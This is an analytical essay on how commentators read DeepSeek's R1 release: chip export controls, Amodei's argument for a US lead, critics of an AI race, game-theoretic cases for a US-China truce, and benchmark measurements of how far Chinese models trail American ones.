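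In an interview with ChinaTalk a week later, Amodei connected this to safety. If the two countries were level, he said, neither would have much reason to stop for safety work without very strong evidence of danger. With a two-year lead, American companies could spend perhaps six months making their systems safe and still be ahead. They could get that lead by moving faster, but then they would have less time to be careful. Holding China back would widen the lead without using up that time. He thought two years was the largest achievable gap, and he admitted that the plan might be futile.

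The plan requires more than chip controls. A two-year lead is no use if Chinese spies can steal a finished model, and Amodei called preventing that for two years "quite challenging". He thought running a stolen model would not be very difficult, though using it to develop the next one would be. American companies also compete with each other, so each might use the lead to get ahead of its domestic rivals. Amodei's answer was that these companies, unlike the United States and China, could all be bound by one law, though legislators would still have to pass it.

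His argument also depends heavily on when the critical period falls. He told ChinaTalk that China would probably catch up in chips within 10 to 15 years, but that the critical period would come in 2026, 2027 or at the latest 2030. On that forecast, a delay of a few years may be decisive. If the critical period instead comes in the 2040s, there is more reason to worry that the controls will have helped China build its own chip industry by then.

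Anthropic competes with DeepSeek, so it stood to gain from the policy that Amodei, its chief executive, recommended. It also buys AI chips, and it would pay more for them if Chinese companies could bid freely. Amodei wrote that he wasn't discussing whether DeepSeek threatened American AI companies, and added that many people greatly exaggerated the threat. 404 Media's *Anthropic CEO Says Limiting China’s Access to AI Chips Is 'Existentially Important'* described his proposal as choosing all-powerful American-owned AI over all-powerful Chinese-owned AI. His commercial interest is a reason to distrust claims that only Anthropic can check, such as what Sonnet cost. It matters less for his claims about the cost trend or the price of a million chips, which others can calculate.

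The emphasis varied even within Anthropic. Two days before the essay, co-founder Jack Clark headlined his newsletter "DeepSeek means AI proliferation is guaranteed" (Clark (2025), in *Import AI 397*). Both views can be true if models as capable as R1 spread everywhere while the most advanced ones need clusters that few can build. In that case, the controls can protect only a lead at the frontier and can't keep any given ability out of China for long.

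### Whether R1 came too early to test the controls

The main argument about timing came from Heim and Huang, who thought real restrictions began only in October 2023 because the first rules had left the H800 on sale. DeepSeek trained V3 on H800s, which Nvidia presumably shipped before that date, and High-Flyer had bought 10,000 A100s in 2021, before there were any controls. A sales ban affects companies only once they need to replace their chips or add many more. Heim and Huang expected the controls to have a large effect if the next generation of models needed 100,000 chips for training.

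The Foundation for American Innovation, a Washington think tank that favours technological growth, added in *DeepSeek’s Success Reinforces the Case for Export Controls* (2025) that Nvidia had only just begun to ship Blackwell chips. Chinese companies could make up for slightly inferior chips with clever engineering and higher electricity bills, but this would get harder as American companies installed newer generations and their own chips wore out. The foundation estimated that a new generation takes two to three years to develop and deliver, so counting from October 2023, the controls should have a visible effect between late 2025 and late 2026.

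The argument is right about the H800s, so R1 is little evidence about the rules of October 2023. But the argument doesn't account for the 10,000 H100s, because the United States had banned their sale to China from the start. Amodei thought DeepSeek must have obtained any H100s by smuggling. He took the small number as evidence that the controls worked, since without them DeepSeek would have had only H100s. Nvidia maintained that DeepSeek had complied fully with the rules.

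The test may also never happen. According to Patel and colleagues, Nvidia had made more than a million H20s in the previous nine months, all legal to sell to China. If Chinese companies kept buying them and did well, supporters of controls could again reply that nobody had tried proper ones.

### What to tighten

Amodei, Heim and Huang, RAND and the Foundation for American Innovation all wanted to stop sales of the H20. Amodei argued that the H20 is good at running models, while Heim and Huang and RAND pointed to its fast memory. To generate each token, a chip has to fetch the model's parameters and attention cache from memory, so memory speed often limits output more than arithmetic speed does. Reasoning models generate a lot of text, both in use and during reinforcement learning, so a chip that is poor for pretraining can still be very useful. RAND added that the United States had restricted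 sales of high-bandwidth memory in December 2024 but still let China buy the same kind of memory inside an H20.

This case is weaker for DeepSeek's own models than for most. Epoch AI calculated that latent attention adds arithmetic but saves so much memory that V3's speed on long texts depends on arithmetic rather than memory. The H20 is slow at arithmetic. Patel and colleagues nevertheless thought DeepSeek had benefited from the H20's larger and faster memory.

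RAND mostly blamed slow government. The Commerce Department recognised its mistake over the H800 within a month of the October 2022 rules, but took until October 2023 to ban the chip. Reports that it planned to restrict high-bandwidth memory came out in July 2024, five months before it acted, which gave Chinese companies time to stockpile. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC had also made at least hundreds of thousands of chip components for Huawei in violation of the controls. RAND wanted the Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs the controls for the Commerce Department, to hire people who understand chips and to update the rules as the technology changed.

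According to RAND, an earlier ban on the H800 would have forced DeepSeek to train V3 on H20s. With 2,048 H20s, the training would have taken more than a year instead of eight weeks. But about 13,700 H20s would have matched the computing power of DeepSeek's cluster, and DeepSeek may have owned 30,000. Training on so many slower chips would have been harder to organise, so an earlier ban would probably have delayed V3 but might not have prevented it.

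RAND also answered the argument that scarcity makes engineers more inventive. It argued that a company short of chips can run fewer experiments, and that if less computing power led to better ideas, poorly equipped start-ups would be in the lead. The evidence on how much computing power such experiments need is mixed. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) catalogued 36 pretraining improvements used in Meta's Llama 3 or DeepSeek's V3, and estimated how much computing power each had taken to develop. It concluded that limits on computing power alone would probably not slow such discoveries dramatically, and that even a limit of eight H100s could have allowed some of them. But for the improvements that did need substantial resources, the amount was doubling every year, which favours RAND's argument in the long run. RAND's researchers also disagreed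 among themselves. According to a RAND newsletter, Carter Price and Brien Alkire thought the chip restrictions had pushed companies like DeepSeek to optimise, which lowered their costs.

The Foundation for American Innovation argued that export controls should cover the H20 because DeepSeek's engineering had made up for the weaknesses of chips like it. This was a poor reason. DeepSeek's published methods were for the H800, and Amodei pointed out that DeepSeek could not have trained V3 on H20s because they are unsuited to training. The foundation also wanted Congress to pass the Remote Access Security Act. A ban on sales doesn't stop Chinese companies from renting banned chips in foreign data centres, and the act would let the Commerce Department control such rentals. The House had passed the bill in 2024, but the Senate had not. The foundation preferred it to the AI diffusion rule, which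 it thought too complex.

It differed from Amodei most sharply over domestic safety rules. It predicted that hundreds or thousands of open models would reach the level of GPT-4 and the early reasoning models, and concluded that any attempt to license their release would fail. It recommended instead that governments prepare defences against misuse and that American companies publish the best open models themselves. In Amodei's plan, the lead is partly meant to give the United States room to regulate its own developers. Someone who supports chip controls but opposes such regulation has no plan for using part of that lead for safety.

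### Weak policy at home

In *What DeepSeek r1 Means—and What It Doesn't* (2025), Dean Ball, a researcher at George Mason University's Mercatus Center, thought R1 had exposed problems in American policy that chip controls could not solve. He agreed that the controls still mattered, but he never expected them to stop one Chinese company from building one good model. The reinforcement learning behind R1 was a fairly simple idea, and he wrote that discovery "can be neither export controlled nor monopolized". Countries benefit from AI by running it for millions of people, which takes far more chips than training does, and Ball thought the controls could limit use on that scale.

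Heim and Huang made a similar distinction, writing that AI companies typically use 60% to 80% of their computing power to run models. A shortage of computing power would raise China's costs and slow the spread of AI through its economy. It would have less effect on military or intelligence uses that need only a few copies of a model, so the controls may do little to prevent some of the uses that most worry hawks.

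Ball saw the weakness most clearly in open models. Meta was the only American company that published frontier models with open weights, and in 2024 Congress had nearly passed a bill that would have let the Commerce Department ban such releases. Ball thought open models were not yet dangerous enough to outweigh their benefits to researchers, businesses and governments. Amodei called the issue mostly a "red herring". He cared about how strong a model was, and he didn't want China to get a very powerful one by theft or free download.

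Ball also feared that inconsistent state laws would slow American companies down, as analysts expected state legislators to introduce as many as a thousand AI bills in 2025. R1 is poor evidence for this. Most of the bills he described were not yet law, and DeepSeek caught up for reasons other than state regulation. He might still have been right about the harm the bills would do, but he could have made the same argument without R1.

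### The call to build faster

Some organisations responded to the competition mainly by asking the government to help American companies move faster. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, had recommended this on the day DeepSeek released R1. Its *Promote and Protect America's AI Advantage* (2025) called for less red tape and faster infrastructure construction, as well as better security for data centres and high-risk models.

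OpenAI used R1 to make the same kind of case. In a March submission on the White House's planned AI strategy, OpenAI (2025) wrote that DeepSeek "shows that our lead is not wide and is narrowing". It asked the federal government to override state laws on the security of advanced models, protect companies' ability to train on copyrighted material, and help get data centres built. It still wanted to keep advanced chips from China but proposed removing the diffusion rule's caps on exports to friendly countries, so that more of the world would use American AI.

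OpenAI had commercial reasons to want all of this, and R1 is better evidence for some of it than for the rest. A narrower lead is a reason to build more data centres if the lead comes from chips. DeepSeek's success seems less relevant to copyright, except that a Chinese company can ignore American law. The submission is also in tension with itself, since it presented R1 as a sign of a narrowing lead but described the model's reasoning as at best on par with several American models.

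For people whose main concern is safety, it matters whether the United States stays ahead by building faster or by holding China back. Amodei accepted that the United States would need some acceleration, but he considered it a drawback because it leaves less time for testing. In its submission, OpenAI treated speed as a benefit in itself and proposed that companies' work with the government on security testing be voluntary.

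### Predictions that events could test

Amodei and his allies made several predictions that later evidence could contradict, though most of them lack an exact date.

- Few companies would keep pace in reasoning models. Amodei expected the period in which several companies could make good ones to end "rapidly" as training budgets grew. Patel and colleagues likewise expected it to take longer for one company to match another's abilities.
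- The gap in computing power would grow. Amodei expected the American advantage to increase greatly with the next generation of clusters, because of the controls. Ball thought the gap between the two countries' best models could widen as well, once American companies had installed Blackwell chips.
- Chinese chips would not compete with American ones "any time soon". Amodei and Pottinger wrote that China would need years, if not decades, to catch up in quality and quantity. They quoted the head of ASML, which makes the most advanced chipmaking machines, as expecting a lag of 10 to 15 years. RAND thought Huawei was falling further behind.
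- Very powerful AI would probably arrive in 2026 or 2027. In a March 2025 submission to the government, Anthropic (2025) wrote that it could come as soon as late 2026 or 2027.

The predictions about computing power and about models need separate checks. Amodei's argument depends on a chip shortage holding back China's best models. If American companies pulled far ahead in computing power but Chinese models stayed only a few months behind, he would have been right about the hardware but wrong about how much it mattered. A wide gap between the models would support him only if the chip shortage had caused it.

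## The reading that the race itself is the mistake

The day after DeepSeek released R1, MIT Technology Review's *There can be no winners in a US-China AI arms race* (2025) argued that neither country could win the contest American politicians and companies described. The essay claimed that the gap between the leading American and Chinese models had "essentially disappeared" and that chip controls had backfired by pushing China towards self-sufficiency. It suggested that OpenAI and Anthropic talked about "beating China" to align themselves with the incoming Trump administration, and linked to Amodei and Pottinger's op-ed as an example. It called on the two governments to work together to identify and reduce threats from AI.

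The essay based its claim of near-equal results on R1-Lite-Preview, an early version that DeepSeek had shown in November 2024, and wasn't a response to R1 itself. The phrase "essentially disappeared" was too strong, since even the finished R1 trailed o1 on several tests.

Over the next few weeks, people used R1 to make four separate arguments against treating AI as a race, often without distinguishing between them. Some argued that a short lead can't give developers enough time for safety work, and some that racing makes developers cut precautions. Others argued that Americans had mistaken a private company for a state project, or that open weights endanger every country, whoever is ahead.

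### A lead too short to buy time

Alex Lintz, who works on AI governance, urged people in AI safety to rethink their plans after R1. He recalled that most had thought the United States was about two years ahead of China. He now estimated the lead at roughly 3 to 12 months, though he admitted it was hard to tell because American companies keep their best models private. He also expected China to be able to steal American models. He therefore doubted any plan that relied on a large American lead, whether to dominate China or to slow down and work on safety.

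Amodei planned to spend perhaps six months of a two-year lead on safety. Those six months would use up half of a 12-month lead, and if the lead were only three months, China would catch up halfway through the safety work.

Amodei could reply that he never claimed a two-year lead already existed, and that he wanted chip controls to widen the gap. So Lintz was right that the lead in January 2025 was too short for the plan, but R1 couldn't show that the lead would stay that short.

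A lead can also shrink through distillation once the leader puts its model on sale. A company could avoid this by keeping its best model for internal use, but then outside researchers could not examine it. Lintz already expected companies to release less of their best work, and he worried that outsiders would know less about how far AI had advanced. Protecting a lead this way would make it harder to check whether the company was using its lead to work on safety.

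### What racing does to precautions

On 27 January, the day of the sell-off, Steven Adler announced that he had left OpenAI late the previous year after four years there, most recently in AI safety. He called a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI about as capable as people across most kinds of work, "a very risky gamble, with huge downside". No company had solved alignment, the problem of keeping AI working towards human goals, and he thought faster racing made a solution in time less likely. Adler described the companies as stuck in "a really bad equilibrium" (Nolan, 2025, *Another OpenAI researcher quits*). A less careful competitor may overtake a company that wants to be careful, so all of them speed up. He wanted them to be candid about the regulation needed to stop this.

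The posts that Nolan quotes don't mention DeepSeek, and Adler had left before R1 came out. Newsio's *China's AI balancing act* (2024) reported in December that Max Tegmark had called the contest between the two countries a "suicide race". Tegmark is a physicist at MIT and president of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk. Opponents of the race had therefore reached their conclusion before the release, just as Amodei had reached his about tighter controls.

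R1 gave critics of the race a new example. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called it "invigorating to have a new competitor" and announced that OpenAI would bring some releases forward. Mowshowitz took this to mean that OpenAI would go faster and take fewer precautions. He may be right, but Altman's statement doesn't establish it, because a company can finish testing a model and still release it early.

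Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian pioneer of machine learning who led the first International AI Safety Report, made the more general prediction in an interview for VinFuture Prize's *‘AI godfather’ sounds the alarm on growing risks in the AI race*. He said that countries trying to outpace each other might overlook safety. *AI arms race 'risks amplifying the existential dangers of superintelligence'* (Clarke, 2025) reported his warning about an arms race that the panic over DeepSeek had triggered. *DeepSeek, ChatGPT and the race towards artificial general intelligence* (Ledeatte, 2025) likewise expected the new competition to speed up progress at the expense of safety.

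American companies felt this pressure even without a Chinese competitor, however. When Jan Leike resigned as co-head of OpenAI's long-term safety team in 2024, he complained that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". An agreement between Washington and Beijing would not by itself stop OpenAI, Google and Anthropic from racing each other. In an interview with Euronews (2024), Tegmark described an arms race among American companies that only national safety standards could stop. He was optimistic that global standards would come too.

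Race talk matters here mainly because it can persuade governments not to set such standards. It was common in Washington long before R1. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how the defence contractors Palantir and Scale AI urged the Pentagon to spend more on AI to counter China, and both won lucrative contracts. The Pentagon's AI budget request rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. So if governments and companies sped up in 2025, R1 is only one possible cause.

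Amodei agreed with much of Adler's diagnosis, but his remedy was to put one side far ahead, which fails if the leader keeps racing anyway. Adler wanted rules for everyone, and those fail if a serious competitor stays outside them.

### A private company or a national project

Yishan Wong, a former chief executive of Reddit, thought people were overreacting to R1 because it came from China. He imagined a laboratory in the American Midwest that could not afford the newest chips, found clever ways to economize and published them. He thought other developers would have copied the methods and welcomed the advance. To him, R1 was less like Sputnik than like the rise of Google, which had also explained its methods publicly.

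DeepSeek is owned by a hedge fund, which supports his view. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, who studies Chinese AI, told the Washington Post that DeepSeek had not been the "chosen one" among Chinese start-ups. Others had received more government money and contracts, and he thought R1 had largely surprised the Chinese government. The Soviet state built and launched Sputnik, so comparing R1 to it suggests a national programme that Sheehan did not see.

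Noah Smith, an economist who writes the newsletter Noahpinion, was less sure. He expected to learn that the government had helped DeepSeek more than anyone had disclosed, because the model's political censorship seemed too thorough for a company to have managed alone. That is weak evidence, because China requires every public chatbot to follow the Communist Party's line, whether or not the state helped build it.

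The hawks' main worry remains even if Wong and Sheehan were right about R1, because the Chinese government could later take over or direct a private company's work. Sheehan expected official attention to bring DeepSeek more resources and more political scrutiny.

The argument is a stronger objection to forecasts that treat each country as a single actor. Mowshowitz pointed out that Amodei's "bipolar" world contained only America and China, when it might contain several competing companies in each country. It was not obvious that governments would control those companies, or that the companies would act together. This is also a problem for supporters of cooperation, because two governments can keep an agreement only if they can make their own developers follow it.

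### Open weights and shared dangers

In the VinFuture interview, Bengio called the spread of cheaper and more powerful AI a "double-edged sword" because it also makes misuse easier. R1 was a clear example, since anyone could download its weights. A criminal can use a downloaded model just as well whether it is American or Chinese, so winning the race would not make either country safe.

An essay in MIT Technology Review used this danger as a reason for the US and China to cooperate. It compared AI with nuclear weapons and argued that governments can deter each other because each has something to lose, while extremist groups may be willing to cause harm regardless. Both governments would therefore gain from safeguards against such groups, even if they remained rivals in everything else.

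This argument does not require trusting claims about who is ahead, but it depends on open models becoming dangerous enough to matter. Ball thought they had not reached that point by January 2025, and R1's test scores do not prove him wrong. The argument concerns later models, whose safeguards governments would have to agree on before developers released them. Mowshowitz thought governments could still limit the use of a model after its release by making it illegal to host. Companies, research laboratories and cloud providers would mostly obey, but determined individuals, the essay's main concern, would not.

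The two countries also have different incentives. DeepSeek had gained worldwide attention by giving its model away, while most leading American companies kept theirs closed. Liang had said in late 2024 that DeepSeek would not move to closed models, because building a strong technical ecosystem had to come first. Mowshowitz noticed the word "first" and thought Liang might change his mind once he had that ecosystem. Until then, a common limit on open weights would hurt DeepSeek more than OpenAI. It would also reduce a safety benefit of open release, which lets outside researchers study the model directly.

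### Mowshowitz's support for controls without a race

Mowshowitz doesn't belong fully to either camp. He supported the chip controls, agreed with Amodei that the United States should stop selling the H20 to China, and saw R1 as evidence that the controls were working. But he condemned Amodei's essay as "jingoism" because it called on America to seek a decisive advantage by using AI to build better AI. He was especially disappointed that the call came from Anthropic, a company founded to make AI safe.

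He feared that the United States might rush to build AI more capable than people in order to beat China, with no plan for keeping humans in control of it. He also feared that the country might give up its advantage by dropping chip controls and publishing its strongest models. He thought either mistake could end in catastrophe, so he wanted to restrict China's access to chips without using China as a reason to hurry.

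The two halves of this position are compatible in principle, because American developers face less pressure and can be more careful if China has fewer chips. The two are harder to combine in politics, because many officials support chip controls as a way to win the race. China may also see the controls as an attempt to hold it down and become less willing to negotiate. Mowshowitz's position required a government that would withhold chips without seeking dominance, and then offer to talk.

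He did think talks were possible. DeepSeek had signed a Chinese set of voluntary safety commitments, similar to those international developers made in Seoul in 2024. He considered the Chinese commitments largely symbolic and far from sufficient, but a very good sign that the two sides could coordinate.

### Smith's case against slowing AI by law

Smith concluded from R1 that the United States could no longer make AI safe by slowing it down. He was thinking of Joe Biden's executive order on AI, which required developers of advanced models to test them and report the results to the government, and a California bill that would have made developers liable for major disasters their AI caused. Trump had just revoked the order, and California's governor had vetoed the bill in 2024. Smith argued that such rules add costs for American companies without slowing Chinese ones. He thought they might have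 made sense when only the United States had frontier models, but would now give China the lead.

He still supported some safety work, suggesting that the government could pay for alignment research and for monitoring AI systems, since neither would slow American companies down. This is the usual hawkish reply to calls for restraint, and it is strongest when only one side would be restrained.

Its strength depends partly on the length of the delay. If the United States is six months ahead, a two-week test uses up about 8% of its lead, while a year-long pause more than erases it. Smith didn't estimate how long the executive order or the California bill would have delayed anyone.

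The effect of an American slowdown also depends on whether Chinese developers can take the lead or only follow. DeepSeek had followed OpenAI with R1, and Mowshowitz thought following was fundamentally easier than leading. If Chinese companies mostly follow, a slowdown will leave them less to copy, and the gap may hardly change. If they can lead, they will close the gap and then pull ahead. Lintz thought nobody knew which was true, and doubted that anyone would ever be certain enough to persuade American decision-makers to risk slowing down.

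Smith's support for export controls weakens his conclusion. He believed that the controls were effective and that hardware was the one advantage America could still protect. If he was right, the controls should give American legislators some room to impose rules without immediately losing the lead.

His argument does not apply to rules that bind both countries. Lintz also believed that America's lead had shrunk and that it had become harder for America to slow down alone, but he concluded that an international agreement was far more important than people had thought. He was unsure whether R1 had made such an agreement more likely.

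### Whether a short lag helps or prevents agreement

Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race*, made the most careful case that close competitors should stop racing. They imagined a ten-mile footrace in which the winner gets $50 million and the loser is shot. A runner who starts half a mile from the finish while the opponent starts at the beginning might reasonably run, but two runners who start level should agree to cancel the race.

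A small calculation shows the reasoning. Suppose a country values winning the AI race at +100 and losing it at −100. A truce that lets both countries enjoy the benefits of AI without dominating each other is worth +20. If the country's chance of winning is p:

value of racing = 100p − 100(1 − p) = 200p − 100

With a 90% chance of winning, racing is worth +80, so the leader prefers to race. With a 50% chance, it is worth 0, so a truce is better. In this example, both countries prefer a truce when each has between a 40% and a 60% chance of winning. The range is wider if they dislike risk, because the result of a race is least certain when the odds are even.

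The calculation changes if racing also brings a 20% chance of an accident as bad for both countries as losing, and a truce avoids that risk. The value of racing then falls to 160p − 100, and both countries prefer a truce when each has between a 25% and a 75% chance of winning. Someone who takes the danger of uncontrolled AI seriously can therefore favour a truce even when their country has a clear lead. The numbers are invented, but the example shows why hawks and supporters of cooperation can agree about the lag and still disagree about what to do.

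Goldstein and Salib considered the objection that AI might have "momentum", meaning that each step ahead is worth more than the one before. For example, a model that is 5% better might bring a 5% advantage, while one that is 10% better might bring a 20% advantage. They accepted that, in that case, a country already ahead would have reason to race harder. But they argued that two evenly matched countries would gain little from their first steps, and that each could cancel the other's gains by matching its spending.

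That answer is not fully convincing. The first step is worth more than its immediate 5%, because a country has to take it before it can reach the larger gains. If small leads grow into large ones, both sides may be most afraid to pause when they are tied.

The bigger difficulty is cheating. Each country may prefer a truce to a race and still do best if the other stops while it secretly continues. Suppose the United States is six months ahead and both countries agree to stop. If China secretly continues at its old pace, it will catch up in six months. Inspectors who take nine months to notice would be too late, but with a two-year lead they would have 15 months to spare. A short lead therefore makes a truce more attractive but undetected cheating more dangerous. It favours agreement only if each side can detect cheating faster than the other can exploit it.

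Goldstein and Salib thought detection was feasible because the most powerful systems would need large, conspicuous industrial sites. They proposed a joint laboratory with one American and one Chinese chief executive, and with control and profits split equally. If the laboratory had the best models, the two governments would not need to watch every other developer so closely. They cited New START, the nuclear arms treaty between the United States and Russia, as a precedent for verification, but acknowledged that its mechanisms had broken down after Russia's invasion of Ukraine.

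R1 makes this plan harder in one respect. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 chips, and a cluster that size is much easier to hide than one of 100,000. Goldstein and Salib replied that DeepSeek could make far better models with a massive cluster, so the best ones would still need conspicuous sites. But efficiency gains also shrink the cluster needed to train a model of any given level of danger. If the requirement falls threefold a year, as Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024, a model that needs 100,000 chips today will need about 11,000 in two years. Inspectors could monitor the training of the most advanced models but would gradually lose the ability to detect the training of less advanced ones.

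The joint laboratory also solves a different problem from Adler's. It is meant to give both countries transformative AI at about the same time, so that neither dominates the other. It would slow development only if its owners chose to, and it might have to work quickly to stay ahead of every private company.

Goldstein and Salib considered the best Chinese model a generation behind, because OpenAI had announced o3, a stronger successor to o1, a few weeks before DeepSeek released R1. By their reasoning, a comfortable American lead would weaken the case for a truce. R1 therefore supports their case only to the extent that it raised China's chance of winning or showed that the United States could not be confident of winning.

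### What opponents of the race expected

These arguments also led to predictions.

- American leads should stay short. Lintz's range of 3 to 12 months is the most precise version. Chinese models that kept arriving within a year of American ones would support him, while a gap that grew towards two years would support Amodei.
- Race rhetoric should speed up development and weaken precautions. Earlier releases, shorter tests and abandoned safety rules would all fit, but American companies also compete with each other. The clearest evidence would be officials or companies citing China as their reason for dropping a specific precaution.
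- Beijing and Chinese developers should be open to shared safety rules. Mowshowitz's hopes rested on voluntary promises, so a stronger test is whether China would accept rules that outsiders could check. The early signs were poor: after the international AI summit in Paris that February, RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?* described the necessary cooperation between the two countries as looking "more distant than ever".

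The prediction about Beijing is the hardest to test, because China can't accept or reject an offer that Washington never makes.

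## How far Chinese models have trailed American ones

After R1, people who said China was catching up and people who denied it were often measuring different things. Some counted the months between an American model reaching a level of ability and a Chinese model reaching it (the capability lag). Others compared test scores, users' preferences between two answers, or the cost of equally good work. R1 looks level with American models on some of these measures and well behind on others.

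R1 was released about four months after o1-preview and only weeks after the full o1. Amodei instead compared V3 with American models and judged it about as good as ones 7 to 10 months older. Other comparisons support his range. When SemiAnalysis combined several tests into one score, V3 got 94.1 and GPT-4o, which was seven months older, got 95.5. According to yaroslavvb's *How far behind is open-source AI?*, V3 was level with Claude 3 Opus on an index run by Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, and therefore 9.8 months behind. American companies had been improving V3's type of model for years, whereas OpenAI had only just introduced the type R1 belonged to.

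Whether R1 had caught up with American models depends on the measure. It matched o1 in contest mathematics and was far cheaper to use, but it fell well short of o1 on factual questions. According to The Next Web (2026), R1 briefly matched the top American model in February 2025 on Arena, a website where people vote between two anonymous answers.

### Months, points and percentages

Epoch AI keeps the longest consistent record. Its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many benchmarks, or standard tests, into one score per model. Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) scores 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) scores 150. Epoch AI found that an American model always had the highest score from 2023 to the end of 2025. Chinese models trailed by seven months on average, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months. R1 scored 139.3, about 3 points below o1, and Epoch's margins of error for the two models overlap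 slightly.

Points can be converted into months if the top score rises steadily. According to Epoch AI, it has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first reasoning models came out, and other estimates put the rate at about 15. A lag of 6.5 months then comes to:

6.5 ÷ 12 × 14 = 7.6 points

6.5 ÷ 12 × 15 = 8.1 points

So a lag of about half a year is a gap of about 8 points, which is only 5% of the 154 points that Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored in November 2025. A model can therefore trail another by half a year and score only a few percent lower. The percentage is small because scores were already high in March 2023, when GPT-4 scored 126. The top score rose by just 28 points over the next 32 months, and 8 points is more than a quarter of that rise.

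The lag in months also depends on how fast scores are rising. Before reasoning models, the top score rose by 6 points a year, and at that rate a gap of 8 points would be a lag of 16 months. The longest lag Epoch recorded, 14 months, would have been a gap of about 7 points. The lag can therefore shrink from 14 months to six without Chinese models getting any closer in ability, because American models have started to improve faster.

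Converting between months and points is imprecise because companies release models in jumps. Epoch AI compared open-weight with closed models since January 2026 and found an average lag of four months and an average gap of 8 points. On the steady trend, a four-month lag would be a gap of only about 5 points. Epoch also said the 8-point gap was similar to the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released roughly eight months apart.

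Bloomberg Intelligence, the research arm of the financial news company, put the gap between Chinese and American models at 9% in May 2026 and a record low of 6% in June, after an average of 10% to 15% over the previous year, according to ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) gave a new low of around 3%, though the two figures may have been calculated differently. Converting such a percentage into months requires knowing how fast the leading score is rising. If it rises by 1% a month, a model 6% behind is about six months behind.

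The fall to 6% also depended on very few models, because a series that compares only the best models can change a lot when one company releases a strong one. The fall came when GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Zhipu AI (also called Z.ai), topped a global ranking for agentic coding, in which a model carries out programming tasks over many steps. Bloomberg's analyst Robert Lea thought the release of Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, showed that Zhipu's success was not a one-off.

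### What voters prefer

Stanford's institute for human-centred AI made the boldest claim in its annual AI Index, which said the gap had "effectively closed" (Stanford HAI, 2026). The Index based this on ratings from Arena. In March 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had the top rating, 1,503, and the highest-rated Chinese model, from ByteDance, had 1,464. The Next Web reported the 39-point difference as 2.7%.

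Arena's ratings work like those in chess, where the difference between two players predicts how often each will win:

expected share of votes = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−39 ÷ 400)) ≈ 0.56

Voters who expressed a preference would thus choose the American model about 56 times in 100. That advantage is small, but 2.7% is not a meaningful measure of it, because subtracting 1,000 from every rating would leave all the predictions unchanged and turn the same gap into 8.4%. The Next Web also compared the 2.7% with gaps of 17.5 to 31.6 percentage points on major benchmarks in May 2023. Those are differences in test scores rather than ratings, so the comparison exaggerates how much the American lead shrank.

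Votes are also a poor guide to how well models do difficult work. People can tell which answer is clearer or more pleasant, but may not notice an error in a long proof or a large program. In July 2026, OpenAI ranked only tenth in Arena's text category and DeepSeek 38th, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 dominates new industry benchmarks at a steep premium*. Yet in Arena's category for agents, where models carry out tasks instead of just answering, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 8.7% above the average model, about two points ahead of GLM-5.2. Stanford's claim is reasonable for popular preference but too strong for general ability.

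### DeepSeek V4 on public and private tests

DeepSeek released V4, the full successor to V3, in April 2026, after a wait that chip shortages may partly explain. DeepSeek estimated that V4 was 3 to 6 months behind the best American models. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department office that evaluates AI models, tested the stronger version, V4 Pro, and found it about eight months behind and roughly as capable as GPT-5 (CAISI 2026). On DeepSeek's published scores, V4 looked about as good as GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, which were then two months old.

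CAISI's results, in the percentage of tasks solved, show where the disagreement comes from.

| Test | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | V4's gap to GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (contest mathematics) | 100 | 92 | 97 | 3 |
| PUMaC 2024 (contest mathematics) | 96 | 95 | 96 | 0 |
| SMT 2025 (contest mathematics) | 99 | 94 | 96 | 3 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 96 | 91 | 90 | 6 |
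| FrontierScience (expert science problems) | 79 | 72 | 74 | 5 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (repairing real software) | 81 | 79 | 74 | 7 |
| ARC-AGI-2, semi-private set (abstract puzzles) | 79 | 63 | 46 | 33 |
| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language) | 78 | 60 | 44 | 34 |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking challenges) | 71 | 46 | 32 | 39 |

V4 trailed GPT-5.5 by an average of 4 points on the first six tests and 35 on the last three. Someone who saw only the first six would think DeepSeek had almost caught up.

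Part of the reason is that some tests have become too easy. When the best model scores 99% or 100%, it has little or no room to pull ahead. On SMT, V4's 96% looks close to the other model's 99%, but V4 made four times as many mistakes.

Easy tests can't explain the results in software engineering, however. GPT-5.5 scored about the same on SWE-Bench Verified as on PortBench, while V4 fell from 74% on SWE-Bench Verified to 44% on PortBench. SWE-Bench Verified is public, so developers can tune their models to it, or its problems can get into the training data by accident. CAISI built PortBench and has not published it. Still, the difference doesn't show that DeepSeek tuned its model more than American companies did, because OpenAI's small model GPT-5.4 mini fell further, from 73% to 41%. PortBench may be better at separating the strongest models from the rest.

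To get one figure from all these tests, CAISI borrowed a method from the design of school examinations. It treats models as students and tasks as questions, and looks for the abilities and difficulties that best fit the results:

chance of solving a task = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−(ability − difficulty)))

CAISI then rated the models' ability on a scale where every 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. V4 scored 800, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 999 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. GPT-5.5's 460-point lead over V4 multiplies the odds by about 14, so GPT-5.5 should solve about 93% of tasks that are hard enough for V4 to solve only half.

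The result depends on CAISI's choice to give five subjects equal weight. Hacking and abstract reasoning had one test each in the table, so two of V4's three worst results made up 40% of the total, while the three mathematics tests together made up 20%. A different weighting would probably have produced a shorter lag, though someone worried about dangerous AI might well count hacking for more than contest mathematics.

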